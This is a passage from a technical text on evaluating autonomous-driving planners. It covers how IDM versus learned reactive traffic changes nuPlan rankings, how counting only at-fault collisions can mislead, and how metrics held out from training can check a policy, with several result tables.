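Even a closed-loop result depends on how the other vehicles behave. In nuPlan, reactive vehicles usually follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and the vehicle ahead. Hagedorn and colleagues point out that such vehicles don't respond to cars in neighbouring lanes or to attempts to merge. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, adds that pedestrians and cyclists don't react at all, because their behaviour is hard to model.

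Peng and colleagues replaced the IDM vehicles nearest the car with vehicles controlled by a model trained on recorded traffic. The table shows results on Test14-hard, with this learned traffic in the last two columns.

| Driver | Score, IDM traffic | Score, learned traffic | Success rate | All-core pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 68.8 | 85.9 | 91.5% | 78.7% |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 | 80.9% | 46.7% |
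| PlanTF (imitation) | 60.3 | 73.4 | 79.4% | 67.3% |
| Diffusion-Planner (imitation) | 68.8 | 75.7 | 84.2% | 64.7% |

PDM-Closed beat both imitation planners and the recorded human with IDM traffic, but came last of the four with learned traffic. It uses IDM in its own planning, so it may have benefited from traffic that follows the same model. Although PlanTF led, PDM-Closed avoided complete failure slightly more often, and it scored lower mainly because its driving was less balanced.

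Hagedorn and colleagues tested 14 planners with a different learned traffic model and found that nearly all scores fell. Both their study and nuPlan-R found that IDM traffic distorts rankings, but the results differ for imitation planners in ordinary scenarios. These planners scored worse in Hagedorn and colleagues' tests, whereas PlanTF's score rose from 78.9 to 85.0 in nuPlan-R. Learned traffic is therefore not a neutral standard either, and it may favour planners that imitate the same kind of driving.

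*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends combining at least one test on real recordings with one reactive closed-loop test. If the policy was trained in simulation, the closed-loop test should also use a different traffic model from the one in training. Otherwise, a policy that has learned to exploit how IDM vehicles brake, for example, will pass the test by exploiting the same behavior.

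### Counting only the accidents the car caused

AM counts every accident, but the nuPlan and NAVSIM scores penalise only collisions for which the car is at fault. Even if replayed vehicles could brake, it would make sense not to penalise a car for being hit while it waits at a red light.

The rule can also reverse a comparison between policies. *DriverGym* (Kothari, Perone and colleagues, 2021) tested two policies on 100 recorded scenes. One was trained to imitate human driving, with some disturbed trajectories added to its training data. The other was trained by PPO, with a reward for staying close to the human trajectory. The table gives the average number of collisions over three training runs.

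| Policy | Front | Side | Rear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 9 | 12.3 | 7 | 28.3 |
| PPO | 4.3 | 6 | 27 | 37.3 |

The PPO policy has about half as many collisions as the imitation policy when rear collisions are excluded, but a third more when they are included. Kothari and colleagues attribute the rear collisions to the car's passiveness. They trained the policy among replayed vehicles, which don't react to the car. If the test used replayed vehicles too, some of the rear collisions would not have happened in real traffic. But a policy that is slow to move off or stops without reason is also dangerous on a real road, and counting only at-fault collisions would hide that danger.

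The rule also excuses a car that could have avoided an accident by giving up its right of way. If another driver runs a red light and the car has two seconds to brake but doesn't, the accident is the other driver's fault. Training only on at-fault accidents therefore gives the policy no incentive to learn defensive driving.

NAVSIM's second version ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same kind in that scene. Cao and colleagues introduced this rule to avoid penalising errors in the data or sensible exceptions, such as briefly using the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. But the time-to-collision (TTC) term is a yes-or-no value, so a planner that stays too close for the whole plan can avoid a penalty because the human came too close for a tenth of a second.

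In reactive traffic, it is safest to report all accidents and give the at-fault ones separately. The designer can then check how often the reference policies crash in the scenarios where someone else caused an accident. If the trained policy has 40 accidents that aren't its fault in 5,000 scenarios, and a simple rule-based driver has only 10 in the same scenarios, the policy is probably provoking accidents or failing to avoid them, even if others are legally to blame.

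### Metrics the policy was not trained on

After a policy has trained on a safety metric, a good value could mean that the policy drives more safely or that it has found situations in which the metric is wrong. A metric that was never in the reward is a better check because training gave the policy no incentive to exploit that metric's errors. This check is needed because the car that barely moved, one of the six trained on different rewards, did well on several safety metrics.

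The metric used to check the policy must have different weaknesses from the one used to train it. If a policy trained on TTC learns to tailgate at the same speed as the car ahead, time headway shows the danger, but required deceleration and BTN miss it just as TTC does. TET and TIT also miss it because they are calculated from TTC.

Singh and colleagues cover 33 metrics and list the assumptions behind each of the 22 that depend on a prediction model. Most of the others, including AM and time headway, are calculated directly from what happened. A designer who trained a policy on a prediction-based metric can check the policy with a directly calculated one, or with one that makes a different assumption, such as that the lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can.

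Agreement between two metrics on recorded drives is a less reliable guide to whether one can independently check the other. When Singh and colleagues compared pairs of drives, TIT agreed with TET 94% of the time and with one version of CPI only 37% of the time. Despite that low agreement, TIT and CPI both miss the danger of following too closely, because they assume that the leader holds its speed.

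Metrics with different assumptions can still disagree with the accident record. Singh and colleagues also calculated several metrics for cars in staged near-collision tests on a closed course. For five of these cars, the table shows the share of recorded moments that each metric marked as unsafe.

| Measure | Car 1 | Car 4 | Car 5 | Car 6 | Car 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate (× 10⁻⁵) | 0 | 0 | 1.99 | 0.31 | 2.87 |
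| TTC below 3 s | 3.8% | 15.3% | 20.3% | 5.4% | 16.5% |
| Closer than the RSS gap | 5.7% | 6.5% | 14.8% | 2.9% | 16.4% |

Car 7 had the highest collision rate. It was also the most dangerous by the RSS gap, but car 5 was the most dangerous by TTC. Both metrics rate car 4, which had no collisions, as more dangerous than car 6, which had some. Collisions are rare even in such tests, so the order of cars 4 and 6 by collision rate may be partly chance, and a car that often comes close to colliding may have been lucky. When a held-out metric and the accident rate give different rankings, the designer should run more scenarios before trusting either.

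A held-out metric also becomes less useful as a check when the designer repeatedly uses it to adjust the reward. If the designer changes the reward whenever time headway looks bad, and keeps only the changes that improve time headway, the policy is in effect trained on that metric too. The designer can avoid this by reserving one metric and one set of scenarios for the final test.
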